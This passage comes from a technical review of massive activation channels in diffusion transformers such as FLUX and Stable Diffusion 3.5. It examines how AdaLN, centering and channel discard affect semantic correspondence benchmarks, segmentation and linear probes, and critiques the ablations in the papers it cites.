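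| Channel discard | 1.000 | 0.800 | the whole massive channel | all other channels, unchanged |

**Centering** is enough when the channel is nearly constant. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, it would leave deviations of about 0.5, which are negligible beside the rest of the vector, whose length is 10 or more. In FLUX, deviations of about 4 and 8.5 would remain. Suppose the massive channel is 8.5 above its average in the query and in B, but 8.5 below it in A. After centering, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.88, so the wrong candidate again scores higher, much as in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The average must also come from the right timestep, because massive activations grow as the timestep falls. A moderate error in the average is tolerable. Subtracting 40 from a channel that averages 45 leaves 5, well below the 16 at which the ranking in the example flips.

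Standardization also handles the high-variance case. If the ordinary channels each have a spread of 0.2, dividing by that spread lengthens the query's remaining part from 10 to 50, while a typical deviation in the massive channel becomes 1. Even if that deviation has opposite signs in the query and A, A's score drops by less than 0.001. But standardization gives every channel equal weight, so it also amplifies weak channels that may hold mostly noise.

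Similar channels appear in image recognition models. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a seven-billion-parameter vision transformer, describes channels that are very large at all patches in all images and grow with depth. For features from earlier layers, it recommends principal component analysis or batch normalization, which standardizes each channel with statistics from a batch of images. Removing the large channels after training did not significantly change performance. This result may not hold for DiTs, because their massive channels have spatial patterns of their own.

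LayerNorm does not remove the effect of these channels on cosine similarity. Averaged over 2,432 channels, a value of 45 raises the token's mean by less than 0.02, so subtracting the mean barely changes the vector. Dividing by the token's standard deviation then scales every channel by the same factor, which leaves cosine similarity unchanged. Parupudi's results support this. Correlation similarity, which is the cosine after subtracting each vector's own mean, stayed within 0.0002 of ordinary cosine in rank correlation for every encoder and dataset. The spikes in DiTs survive LayerNorm for the same reason.

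LayerNorm divides every channel by a standard deviation that the massive channel dominates, so the ordinary channels come to depend on the massive one. In language models, a small relative error in such a "rogue dimension" therefore changes every other channel, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, note that RMSNorm, which is similar but doesn't subtract the mean, keeps only a token's direction, apart from applying a learned multiplier to each channel. Cosine similarity already ignores length, so RMSNorm can improve the match only through these multipliers.

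AdaLN supplies these multipliers through its scale s. In the example, a multiplier of 0.02 reduces the massive channel to the equivalent of 0.9, and any multiplier below about 0.35 would make A the better match. The massive channel's pattern remains, scaled down by the same factor. AdaLN also reweights all the other channels, using values learned for generating images, and its shift b adds a constant to each channel that could itself become large. On real features, AdaLN raised PCK by 18 to 34 points in the four DiTs that Gan and colleagues tested.

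It is less clear why AdaLN has a small scale in the channels with massive activations. In their 2026 extension, Gan and colleagues infer the small scale from the large gates α in those channels. But a large α does not imply a small s, and the formula for the features includes s and b but not α. Their plots of the same features before and after AdaLN are better evidence, because they show the spikes shrinking. A scale learned for one layer may not suit another. In *DINOv3*, the final LayerNorm strongly reduces the large channels of the last layer, but applying it to earlier layers lowered performance on some tasks. Gan and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using the AdaLN of the block from which they take the features.

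**Channel discard** needs only a list of channels, not averages or learned scales. Gan and colleagues apply it after AdaLN, to a few channels that remain "weakly massive", and *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2026) uses the same order. The order matters because removing the massive channel before LayerNorm would lower the query's divisor from about 0.93 to about 0.20. The ordinary channels would then be more than four times as large relative to the shift b, which AdaLN adds at a fixed size.

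Discarding the massive channels also deletes any differences between tokens within them, and Turri and colleagues found that the largest channels trace the main subject. Gan and colleagues' later method therefore keeps the massive channels as separate maps. It normalizes each map over the image's tokens and appends it to the features after AdaLN, so that the comparison uses the map's pattern without its size.

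## How much does normalizing or removing the channels improve correspondence?

Gan and colleagues combined AdaLN and channel discard in a matching method called Diffusion Transformer Feature (DiTF). Its benchmark scores are the main evidence of how much massive channels harm matching. On FLUX, the two operations together more than double the share of correctly matched points, and AdaLN alone accounts for about 95% of the gain.

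### The procedure

DiTF needs no training. To match two photographs, a researcher does the following:

1. Resize each photograph to 960 × 960 pixels, encode it with the generator's autoencoder and add noise at a fixed timestep.
2. Run the DiT once and take the residual stream vectors of all image tokens at a middle block.
3. Apply that block's own AdaLN, with the scale and shift that the network computes for this timestep and text.
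4. Set the few channels that are still unusually large to zero.
5. For each query point in the first photograph, choose the position in the second whose vector has the highest cosine similarity.

| Model | Blocks in the network | Channels | Block used | Timestep (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 28 | 1,152 | 14 | 141 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 24 | 1,536 | 9 | 340 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38 | 2,432 | 23 | 380 |
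| FLUX | 57 | 3,072 | 28 | 260 |

In PixArt-α and the two Stable Diffusion models, the vectors come from between the block's attention and feedforward halves and go through the second AdaLN. Some FLUX blocks have only one AdaLN, so the FLUX vectors go through the first.

Gan and colleagues chose the blocks and timesteps by grid search. They show the search for FLUX on SPair-71k, their main benchmark, and don't mention using separate images for it. This may inflate the scores, but probably not by much, because a wide range of timesteps worked well. Step 4 is harder to reproduce because they don't give a threshold for "unusually large" or list the discarded channels.

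### The gain on FLUX

SPair-71k consists of pairs of photographs of objects in the same category, such as two buses, with matching points marked in both photographs. Its test set has 12,234 pairs in 18 categories, according to *Shape-of-You* (2026). AP-10K has similarly marked pairs of animal photographs, and the results below are for pairs from the same species. The table gives PCK at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10.

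| FLUX features | SPair-71k, 0.05 | SPair-71k, 0.10 | AP-10K, 0.05 | AP-10K, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw residual stream | 14.6 | 29.9 | 16.5 | 33.9 |
| With AdaLN | 52.3 | 65.3 | 46.8 | 60.3 |
| With AdaLN and channel discard | 56.3 | 67.1 | 49.7 | 62.2 |

At the 0.10 threshold, AdaLN adds 35.4 points on SPair-71k, and discarding channels adds another 1.8. On AP-10K, the gains are 26.4 and 1.9 points. Discarding channels helps more when matches must be precise, adding 4.0 points on SPair-71k at the 0.05 threshold. At the 0.01 threshold, the full method reaches only 8.3%. For an object 600 pixels long, this threshold is 6 pixels, but each token covers 16 × 16 pixels, so the coarse token grid limits the score.

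Raw FLUX features perform poorly, but much better than chance. A circle with a radius of a tenth of the image's side covers about 3% of a square image, so random guessing would score at most 3%, and the raw features score ten times that. This is expected, because massive channels distort the ranking without erasing the information in the other channels.

### Timestep and text in AdaLN

Gan and colleagues tested the two inputs to AdaLN separately on SPair-71k (PixArt-α uses only the timestep):

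| Input to AdaLN | PixArt-α | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw features) | 35.6 | 24.8 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Text only | – | 17.9 | 36.8 | 20.3 |
| Timestep only | 55.3 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| Timestep and text | – | 54.9 | 58.3 | 63.6 |

The paper states that every DiT gains more than 20 points from AdaLN, but in this table PixArt-α gains 19.7 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 gains 18.5. The value for FLUX with both inputs is 1.7 points lower than the 65.3 in the paper's other ablation, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

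The features in the text-only row still go through LayerNorm, by the AdaLN formula, and differ from the full version only in scale and shift. Yet all three models match worse with them than with raw features. LayerNorm alone therefore can't explain DiTF's improvement, as expected, since it leaves cosine similarity almost unchanged. The improvement must come from the scale and shift that the network computes from the timestep.

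The comparison is slightly biased against the text, though. During training, the side network that computes the scale and shift always receives a timestep, so its output for a text embedding alone may be meaningless. Leaving out the text is less unusual, because developers often drop the prompt from some training examples to allow classifier-free guidance. The text-only scores therefore show that the timestep is necessary, but not that the text's contribution is harmful. In FLUX, adding the text to the timestep even improves correspondence by 2.7 points.

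The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the scale from that of the shift. Either could contribute to the gain, since a shift of the opposite sign could cancel some of the constant that a small scale leaves behind. Running DiTF once with only the scale and once with only the shift would show how much each contributes.

### Would a simpler operation do as well?

The ablations in the preprint lack three controls: LayerNorm without a learned scale and shift, centering, and removing the massive channels from the raw features. Gan and colleagues describe the same two-part method in the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version and report the same headline gains of 9.4 points on SPair-71k and 4.4 points for cross-species matching on AP-10K.

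AdaLN shrinks the massive channels but also reweights all the others, so centering and direct discard are the important controls. Stable Diffusion 3.5 would be the best model for separating the two effects because its single massive channel is almost constant, and zeroing it or subtracting its average would remove nearly all of the distortion. If this raised the score from 39.8 to about 58, the massive channel would explain all of AdaLN's benefit. If the score hardly moved, the benefit would come from reweighting the other 2,431 channels, and massive channels would matter much less for matching than the paper's title suggests. Both controls can reuse the vectors extracted for the raw baseline, so they would take little extra work.

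In their 2026 extension, Gan and colleagues normalized each channel over the tokens of an image after applying AdaLN, apparently without discarding any channels. This scored 64.4% on SPair-71k, averaged image by image, against 64.0% for DiTF. Adding the massive channels back as separate normalized maps raised the score to 64.7%, while adding them at full size lowered it to 63.8%. Normalizing over tokens therefore seems at least as good as discarding the massive channels. But every variant applied AdaLN first, so the comparison can't show whether AdaLN is needed.

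These differences are also small. If the 12,234 test pairs are treated as independent trials, the standard error of a score near 64% is about 0.4 points. Comparing two methods on the same pairs is more precise than that, but Gan and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different noise.

Discarding channels may matter more in Stable Diffusion 3.5 than in FLUX. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scores 58.3% with AdaLN in the conditioning test and 64.6% with the full method. If discarding is the only difference between these two runs, it adds 6.3 points, a quarter of the total gain over raw features. This is a guess, because the tables isolate the effect of discarding only for FLUX.

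### Comparison with a U-Net and DINOv2

The standard U-Net baseline is DIFT, from *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2023). It also adds noise to a real photograph, runs the generator once and matches intermediate features by cosine similarity, but it uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 and leaves the features unmodified. Gan and colleagues compared it with DiTF and DINOv2. The scores below are PCK at 0.10. The first column pools all points, and the others average per-image scores.

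| Features | SPair-71k, pooled | SPair-71k | AP-10K, same species | AP-10K, different species | AP-10K, different family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFT (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 57.7 | 52.9 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| DINOv2 | 55.6 | 53.9 | 60.9 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| DiTF (Stable Diffusion 3.5) | 64.6 | 61.2 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 47.9 |
| DiTF (FLUX) | 67.1 | 64.0 | 62.2 | 61.7 | 48.9 |
| DiTF (Stable Diffusion 3.5) with DINOv2 | 72.2 | 67.4 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 56.7 |
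| DiTF (FLUX) with DINOv2 | 67.6 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 67.1 | 55.6 |

FLUX beats the U-Net by 9.4 points on SPair-71k, but the lead varies greatly by category. On people, FLUX scores 74.2% and DIFT 46.0%, but DIFT is ahead on trains (71.1% against 66.0%) and television sets (63.4% against 60.3%). On AP-10K, the DiTs lead DIFT by more than ten points but lead DINOv2 by only one to four.

These gains can't be attributed to the DiT architecture, because FLUX is also newer and much larger than Stable Diffusion 2.1 and has different training data, a different training objective and a different autoencoder. DiTs also don't always outperform the U-Net. In the conditioning test, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 score 55.3% and 54.9% with AdaLN, below the U-Net's 57.7%. Resolution may also affect the comparison with DIFT, since Gan and colleagues don't give the resolution behind its score. The comparison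 with DINOv2 is fair in this respect, because the DiTs received 960-pixel images with 16-pixel patches and DINOv2 received 840-pixel images with 14-pixel patches, which both produce a grid of 60 × 60 tokens.

The results on PF-Pascal, an older benchmark, look too high and need an independent check. At the 0.05 threshold, FLUX reaches 89.5%, compared with 66.0% for DIFT and 84.9% for the best method in the table trained on labeled keypoints. On SPair-71k, however, the best such method is ten points ahead of FLUX. Some researchers set the PF-Pascal threshold by image size and others by object size, and mixing the two could produce such a jump.

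### Why adding DINOv2 helps

Gan and colleagues combined the two kinds of features by reducing the DiT vectors to 1,280 dimensions with principal component analysis and appending the DINOv2 vectors. The cosine similarity of the combined vectors is a weighted mix of the two separate similarities, so a wrong candidate is chosen only if its combined similarity is the highest. This helps when the two networks make different mistakes. On trains, for example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scores 69.7% and DINOv2 54.3%, but together they score 85.6%. On television sets, DINOv2 scores only 24.2%, and adding it lowers the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 66.5% to 59.6%.

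In the pooled SPair-71k scores, DINOv2 adds 7.6 points to Stable Diffusion 3.5 but only 0.5 to FLUX. In Gan and colleagues' AP-10K results, however, it adds between 5.4 and 6.7 points to FLUX, so the two models' features are unlikely to be redundant. This is evidence against their suggestion that FLUX has learned features similar to those of DINOv2, perhaps because it is larger, trained for longer or shares some training images with it.

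The method of combining the features may explain part of the pattern. Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting each channel's average, so the combined features may have been centered, unlike the DiT features alone. The reduction to 1,280 channels also removes a larger share of FLUX's 3,072 channels than of Stable Diffusion 3.5's 2,432. A run with the reduced DiT features alone would show how much of each gain is due to DINOv2.

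### Precise geometry and video frames

DiTs did not get the best results on HPatches, which tests precise geometry rather than matching between different objects. It has 116 image sequences, 59 with changes in viewpoint and 57 in lighting. The task is to match up to 1,000 points per image and use the matches to estimate a homography, the transformation that maps one view of a flat scene onto another. An estimate is correct if it places the image's four corners within a set average distance of their true positions. With that distance set to one pixel, FLUX with DiTF succeeded on 41.9% of image pairs, DIFT on 45.6%, and SIFT, a matching algorithm that predates deep learning, on 40.2%.

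FLUX's deficit in this comparison came entirely from changes of viewpoint, where it scored 22.0% against 30.4%. On changes of lighting, it was slightly ahead at one pixel (62.5% against 61.9%). A likely reason for the deficit is that every block of a DiT works on the same coarse patches, while a U-Net also has layers with finer grids. Massive channels are a less likely cause, because Gan and colleagues had already applied AdaLN.

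The task on DAVIS is to carry an object's outline from frame to frame of a short video by matching features. FLUX scored 72.2% on the usual average of region overlap and contour accuracy, compared with 70.0% for DIFT and 71.4% for DINO, DINOv2's predecessor. Gan and colleagues report no results for raw FLUX features on HPatches or DAVIS, so we can't tell how much AdaLN helps on either.

### An independent rerun

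In the most useful check on DiTF, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *RelGeo*) reran DiTF with FLUX and DIFT with Stable Diffusion 2.1 on SPair-71k. The scores were 66.9% and 57.6%, both within 0.3 points of those in Gan and colleagues' paper. FLUX also beat Stable Diffusion 2.1 by 8 to 11 points in three tests on SOCO, a newer benchmark. They did not test raw FLUX features, so their results confirm DiTF's final score and its lead over the U-Net, but not the effect of AdaLN.

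FLUX's lead over the U-Net was much smaller on AP-10K. For pairs from the same species, Dai and colleagues measured 52.6% for FLUX and 47.8% for the U-Net, while Gan and colleagues reported 62.2% and 50.3%. A different way of averaging may explain why the two papers' results differ, but it would have to lower the FLUX score by almost ten points and the U-Net score by less than three.

In the rerun, Dai and colleagues also checked whether any of the five highest separate peaks in the map of cosine similarities was a correct match. In the SOCO test that requires picking the right one of several similar parts, at least one of the five was correct for 72.9% of points with the U-Net and 83.5% with FLUX. The highest peak was correct for only 48.9% and 56.6%, respectively. FLUX therefore had a correct match among its five peaks more often than the U-Net, but for about a quarter of all points it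 ranked a wrong peak above that match.

When the comparison included only marked points of the same kind, such as several wheels or legs, FLUX features ranked the correct point first less often than U-Net features did (59.7% against 63.2%). DiT features can therefore be useful for identifying a leg but poor for distinguishing it from the other legs. DiTF had already been applied to these features, so suppressing massive channels doesn't solve this problem.

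### The best scores so far

*RelGeo* addresses the ranking problem by supplementing the features with evidence about each specific pair of images, taken partly from the generator's own attention layers and partly from RoMa, a network trained to align photographs of the same scene. This raised FLUX's score on SPair-71k from 66.9% to 69.4%, or to 70.2% with DINOv2 features. Across all ten tests, the attention evidence alone added 1.8 points on average and RoMa alone added 4.3.

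In Dai and colleagues' comparison, DiTF with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and DINOv2 still has the highest SPair-71k score among methods that need no further training for this task, at 72.2%. GeoAware-SC, which combines U-Net and DINOv2 features, reaches 69.6%, and Fuse2Match, which combines features from three kinds of model, reaches 68.8%. *Shape-of-You* reports 67.9% for a method that trains on matches it generates itself instead of marked points. Small gaps between these scores mean little, because Dai and colleagues average over categories and took the other scores from papers that may average differently.

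On SOCO's test of similar parts, DiTF alone scores 56.6% with FLUX, well below the 72.9% of the best method in the comparison. The GeoAware-SC version of the U-Net with DINOv2 scores 62.9%, and FLUX with both *RelGeo* and DINOv2 reaches 68.4%. The best method was trained on labeled points and uses U-Net and DINO features rather than features from a DiT.

### Video DiTs

Several groups have used video DiTs to track points through a video, mostly without dealing with massive channels directly. Son, An and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Leveraging Video Diffusion Transformer Features for Robust Point Tracking*, compared such models with other networks on DAVIS videos. They took a point's feature in the first frame and found the position with the most similar feature in each later frame. The score is the share of points tracked correctly, averaged over thresholds from 1 to 16 pixels. CogVideoX-5B,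 a video DiT, scored highest at 49.7%, compared with 40.5% for DINOv2 and 38.9% for Stable Diffusion 3, an image DiT.

Son and colleagues conclude that training on video, rather than the DiT architecture, explains the difference. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of video training, because for the video DiTs they matched queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens exchange information in an attention layer. In a standard DiT block, AdaLN reduces the massive channels before these vectors are computed. Son and colleagues describe no AdaLN step for Stable Diffusion 3. If its features came straight from the residual stream, massive channel 810 may have lowered its score considerably. AdaLN more than doubled the same model's score on SPair-71k.

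The use of queries and keys goes back to *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025), which found the best matches in a single layer of each network. This was layer 16 or 17 in two sizes of CogVideoX and in HunyuanVideo. An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own queries and keys. In *Denoise to Track*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the best head in a layer almost always tracked points better than the whole layer. Some heads matched the same point across frames, while others responded to similar content or to nearby positions.

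Yuan and colleagues then removed part of the channels within the chosen head. Video DiTs encode position by rotating pairs of channels, and some pairs rotate faster than others as the position changes. Keeping only the slowest 45% of these frequencies worked about as well as keeping all of them, and removing the fastest 15% improved tracking. As in DiTF, matching improved when the researchers removed channels that mattered to the network but not to the comparison. But the fast channels interfere because they change with position, whereas the channels in DiTF interfere because they are large and constant. None of the three video studies reports the size of massive channels, so how much these channels affect tracking from the residual stream is still unknown.

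A more recent approach retrains the generator as a matcher. *Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026) starts from FLUX.2-klein, adds DINOv3 features to its image tokens and trains a new output stage that predicts the matching positions directly. Such a network doesn't have to rely on the cosine similarity of frozen features, and its output stage can learn to give massive channels little weight.

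## Do the channels harm linear probes and segmentation heads?

Matching by cosine similarity has no weights that training could adjust, so a massive channel keeps all the influence its size gives it. A linear probe learns a separate weight for every channel, and in the ideal case this makes a channel's size irrelevant. Take a probe ŷ = Wx + c and transform its input to z = Ax + d, where A is an invertible matrix. If the transformation only rescales and shifts channels, A has one nonzero factor per channel on its diagonal. A new probe with weights WA⁻¹ and bias c − WA⁻¹d then gives

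WA⁻¹(Ax + d) + c − WA⁻¹d = Wx + c,

which is the original prediction. Any prediction that a probe can make from x, another probe can make from z, and the reverse. A probe with a bias, trained to its exact optimum without a weight penalty, therefore gives the same predictions whether the massive channel of Stable Diffusion 3.5 averages −44.5, −1 or 0. If the channel had exactly the same value at every token, it would simply act as a second bias.

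This assumes that only one set of predictions is optimal. With fewer training examples than channels, many probes can fit the examples perfectly, and the scale of the channels affects which one training finds. FLUX has 3,072 channels, so a small labeled dataset can easily have fewer examples than that. Channel discard is also an exception because setting a channel to zero is not invertible. Discarding a channel can never improve an exact probe's fit to its training data, though it may reduce overfitting.

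### How training makes size matter

Researchers usually train probes by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, stopping before the exact optimum. With a squared-error loss and uncorrelated channels, the curvature of the loss along each weight is proportional to that channel's mean square. The channel with the largest mean square limits the step size, because larger steps would overshoot, so the other channels' weights converge slowly.

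Gan and colleagues published channel statistics that allow a rough estimate of this effect. The table compares each massive channel with the tenth-ranked channel of the same network, on the assumption that the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations.

| Massive channel | Mean square, relative to tenth-ranked channel | Variance, relative to tenth-ranked channel |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | about 350 | about 0.05 |
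| FLUX, first | about 160 | 1.6 |
| FLUX, second | about 105 | 7.2 |

The mean square determines training speed on raw features, and the variance determines training speed after centering. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the massive channel no longer limits the step size after centering, because its variance is only about a twentieth of the tenth-ranked channel's. In FLUX, centering leaves the second massive channel with seven times the variance of the tenth-ranked channel, so standardization works better. If the published figures are variances instead, the first ratio for Stable Diffusion 3.5 rises to about 830, and centering still removes nearly all of it.

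In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a safe step size is one divided by the massive channel's mean square, or about 1/1,980. At that step size, the error in the tenth-ranked channel's weight takes about 1,600 steps to fall to 1% of its initial value. A typical channel has a variance of about 0.1, assuming its values are normally distributed around zero. Its weight takes about 94,000 steps to reach the same 1%, and 61% of the error remains after 10,000. After centering, the typical channel's weight needs about 265 steps if no channel varies more than the tenth-ranked one. Correlations between real channels would change these numbers. Momentum reduces the delay, and so does Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

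A raw probe learns even more slowly to use the small variations of the massive channel itself. Giving this channel a weight w also adds about −44.5w to every prediction, which the bias must cancel. Training therefore has to change the weight and the bias together in an exact ratio, and the loss is almost flat in that direction. With the same step size, this takes about 70 million steps. Adam doesn't solve this, because it adapts the step size for each parameter separately. A raw probe's failure to extract information from a massive channel is therefore weak evidence that the channel holds none.

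A weight penalty does less harm than the size of these channels suggests. If it exempts the bias, the channels' averages don't affect the optimum, because the bias can absorb any shift without penalty. Their spread still matters, since a channel that varies little needs a large weight to influence the prediction. The massive channel of Stable Diffusion 3.5 varies more than a typical channel and less than the tenth-ranked one, so the penalty affects it like any other.

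The penalty becomes a problem if the researcher first divides each token by its length or standard deviation. If a token has 45 in the massive channel and an ordinary part of length 10, this division leaves the ordinary channels 4.6 times smaller than they would be without the massive channel. The probe then needs weights 4.6 times as large to make the same prediction, and the penalty on them is 21 times as high.

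Dividing each token by its own length also breaks the invariance argument, because no fixed matrix A can reproduce a divisor that varies between tokens. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the massive channel dominates the divisor and hardly varies, so the division is close to a fixed rescaling. It also fails to make the rest of each token comparable in length, which is its usual purpose. If the other channels have length 10 in one token and 20 in another, they still differ by a factor of 1.9 after the division. In FLUX, the two massive channels vary enough to change a token's length by about 12%, assuming they vary independently. Dividing by that length changes every other channel too, and a linear probe cannot undo the change.

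### Segmentation with FLUX features

Gan and colleagues ran the only published test of massive channels with a trained readout. In their correspondence paper, they trained a segmentation head on FLUX features extracted with and without AdaLN, keeping all channels. They used ADE20K, a dataset of photographs with a category label for each pixel. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a category divided by their combined area, averaged over categories. Multi-scale testing combines predictions made at several image sizes.

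In their 2026 extension, Gan and colleagues reported the same scores as before with AdaLN, but higher scores for unmodulated features. They also tested their later features, which add the massive channels back as normalized maps.

| Features | mIoU, single-scale | mIoU, multi-scale |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX without AdaLN, 2025 paper | 43.8 | 44.8 |
| Without modulation, 2026 paper | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| FLUX with AdaLN | 53.6 | 54.8 |
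| With AdaLN, normalization and massive-channel maps | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| DINOv2 | 47.7 | 53.1 |
| VPD (Stable Diffusion U-Net) | 53.7 | 54.4 |

In the 2025 paper, AdaLN adds 9.8 points at a single scale and 10.0 at multiple scales, which takes FLUX from below DINOv2 to about level with VPD. AdaLN computes the modulated features from the raw ones, so the raw features must contain at least as much information. The gain must therefore come from making that information easier for the head to use.

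A linear head trained to its optimum would not need most of AdaLN. Gan and colleagues describe extracting features at a selected timestep under a fixed condition, so the scale and shift are the same for every image, and the head could learn them itself. It could not reproduce LayerNorm's division by each token's standard deviation, but in FLUX this divisor varies by only about 12%. If the head was linear, most of the ten points therefore probably reflect slow or incomplete training. If it began with batch normalization, slow training would not explain much of the difference either, because batch normalization would have already rescaled the massive channels before the linear layer.

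It is unclear whether the head was linear. Gan and colleagues say only that they followed DINOv2 in training it, and *DINOv2* (2023) describes three setups. The simplest trains one linear layer on the tokens of the last layer. A stronger version concatenates tokens from the last four layers, uses larger images and tests at multiple scales. The third puts a much deeper head, Mask2Former, on a frozen network with a trainable adapter. The DINOv2 scores in the table match the first two setups for the ViT-L model, so a linear head for FLUX is plausible. But the two scores differ in the number of layers and the image size as well as in multi-scale testing, so the columns are not a uniform comparison.

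The high scores suggest that Gan and colleagues used a head deeper than one linear layer. With a single linear layer, even the largest DINOv2 model reaches only 49.0, which is 4.6 points below FLUX with AdaLN. Until Gan and colleagues specify the head, their result is evidence about trained segmentation heads in general and shouldn't be cited as a linear-probe result.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. With the baseline from the 2026 paper, AdaLN adds 4.8 points at a single scale and 3.6 at multiple scales, half or less of the original gain. The paper doesn't explain why the baseline rose while the scores with AdaLN stayed the same. The cause could be different training settings, since poorly scaled features are more sensitive to learning rate and training length, or it could be a different block or timestep.

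### Depth, and the closest test of the massive channels

The 2026 paper also tests depth estimation on NYUv2, an indoor dataset. The root-mean-square error was 0.256 for unmodulated features and 0.220 for the full method. The choice of prediction head can change the error more than that. In *DINOv2*, the ViT-L model's error on the same dataset fell from 0.384 with a linear layer on one transformer layer to 0.293 with DPT, a multi-layer decoder. The best DINOv2 result was 0.279, from the largest model with DPT, and even the unmodulated DiT features had a lower error. Gan and colleagues don't describe their depth head either, but with an error this low, it probably isn't a single linear layer.

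One of their ablations comes close to isolating the massive channels. It keeps the features after AdaLN and changes only whether the massive channels appear as additional maps, and in what form:

| Features | ADE20K, mIoU | NYUv2, error |
|---|---|---|
| AdaLN only | 55.5 | 0.231 |
| AdaLN and massive channels at full size | 55.2 | 0.239 |
| AdaLN and normalized massive channels | 56.1 | 0.220 |

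A fully optimized head could give the additional channels zero weight, so they would do no harm on its training data. The slightly worse results with the channels at full size could come from large channels interfering with training, or from overfitting. The improvement with normalized maps suggests that the channels are useful once their scale is controlled. All these differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs. It also doesn't test the most direct comparison, which would standardize only the massive channels in the raw features.

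The ablation's baseline row is labelled "Raw DiTF", but it combines the earlier segmentation score with AdaLN (54.8) and the depth error for unmodulated features (0.256), so it is not a reliable starting point for measuring AdaLN's effect.

### How other studies prepare their features

Linear probes for image classification usually average all tokens into one vector. Averaging preserves a massive channel's mean but cancels part of the variation between tokens, so raw averaged features can be even harder to train on than you would expect from the channel statistics. Most available studies of diffusion-trained transformers avoid this problem by normalizing each channel first.

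In *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained early linear probes on several U-Nets and a DiT. They searched for the best layer and noise level and reached 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) applies their protocol to DDT, a DiT variant with a separate encoder, and trains a head with batch normalization and a linear layer for 30 epochs.

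Two studies adopt batch normalization from MAE, the recognition network in which Sun and colleagues found one channel with large values at every token. *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) adapts DiTs for recognition, and *Denoising Autoregressive Representation Learning* (2024) uses a diffusion objective to train decoder-only vision transformers, in which each patch has access only to earlier ones. More recent DiT studies use other methods. *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) computes each channel's mean and standard deviation once over the training set. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) rescales each token separately before averaging.

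| Study | Normalization before the linear classifier | Removes a channel's average? |
|---|---|---|
| *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* | Batch normalization without learned parameters | Yes |
| *Denoising Autoregressive Representation Learning* | Batch normalization | Yes |
| *Should We Skip Diffusion?* | Batch normalization | Yes |
| *Representation by Design in Generation* | Standardization with training-set statistics | Yes |
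| *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* | RMS normalization of each token | No |

After training, batch normalization is a fixed shift and rescaling of each channel, so it makes a linear probe easier to train but doesn't change what the probe can compute. Massive channels are therefore unlikely to have lowered the scores in the first four studies much. RMS normalization doesn't protect a probe in this way. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* takes its features before AdaLN, where any massive channels still have their full size. Its probes are trained without a weight penalty, which avoids one of the problems, and with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which reduces another. But if one network has massive channels and another doesn't, RMS normalization affects their ordinary channels differently.

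*Should We Skip Diffusion?* also classifies images by their nearest neighbours in feature space. This method learns no weights, so massive channels could harm it much as they harm matching. A DiT could then score well with the linear probe but poorly with nearest neighbours on the same features.

The benefit of batch normalization varies even outside diffusion models. *StableRep* (2023) tests it on a recognition network trained on generated images. After 35 epochs of pre-training, batch normalization raised the linear probe's accuracy from 71.4% to 73.5%, but after 105 epochs the probe did slightly better without it (75.4% against 75.2%). A gain from normalization therefore does not prove that a network has massive channels.

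None of these probe protocols treats massive channels separately, and none of the five studies in the table uses FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. *MMDiff* uses frozen FLUX features, but it combines several timesteps and trains multi-layer decoders (DeepLabV3+ for segmentation and DPT for depth). Its results show what a capable decoder can extract, but they are little evidence of how linear probes would perform.

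Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, compared direct matching with a trained linear readout on the same features. They trained networks based on DiT-XL and the similar SiT-XL and measured matching on SPair-71k at each layer. Accuracy rose with depth and then fell. Adding one trained linear convolution improved matching overall, especially in the late layers. Whitening, which centers the channels, removes their correlations and equalizes their variances, had a similar effect. A linear readout can therefore still recover much of the information that direct matching misses in late layers.

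Meng and colleagues attribute the fall to the late layers writing the network's prediction into the residual stream, which obscures the signal useful for matching. Massive channels may also contribute, since Gan and colleagues found them at all layers of DiT-XL, but whitening would remove both kinds of interference. Meng and colleagues also set the feedforward outputs of the early layers to zero. This increased the network's prediction error from 0.385 to 0.418 but improved direct matching. It may also have shrunk a massive channel that builds up over many layers, but Meng and colleagues did not measure this.

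### Comparing a DiT with a U-Net

Comparing unnormalized features could mislead researchers. In the 2025 paper, FLUX's raw features score 43.8 on ADE20K at a single scale, against 53.7 for VPD, which might suggest that the DiT represents scenes less well than the U-Net. With AdaLN, the difference is 0.1 points. Linear probes could mislead in the same way if both networks get the same learning rate and number of steps, because the U-Net probe may be close to its optimum at the end of training while the DiT probe has barely begun to learn the weights of its ordinary channels.

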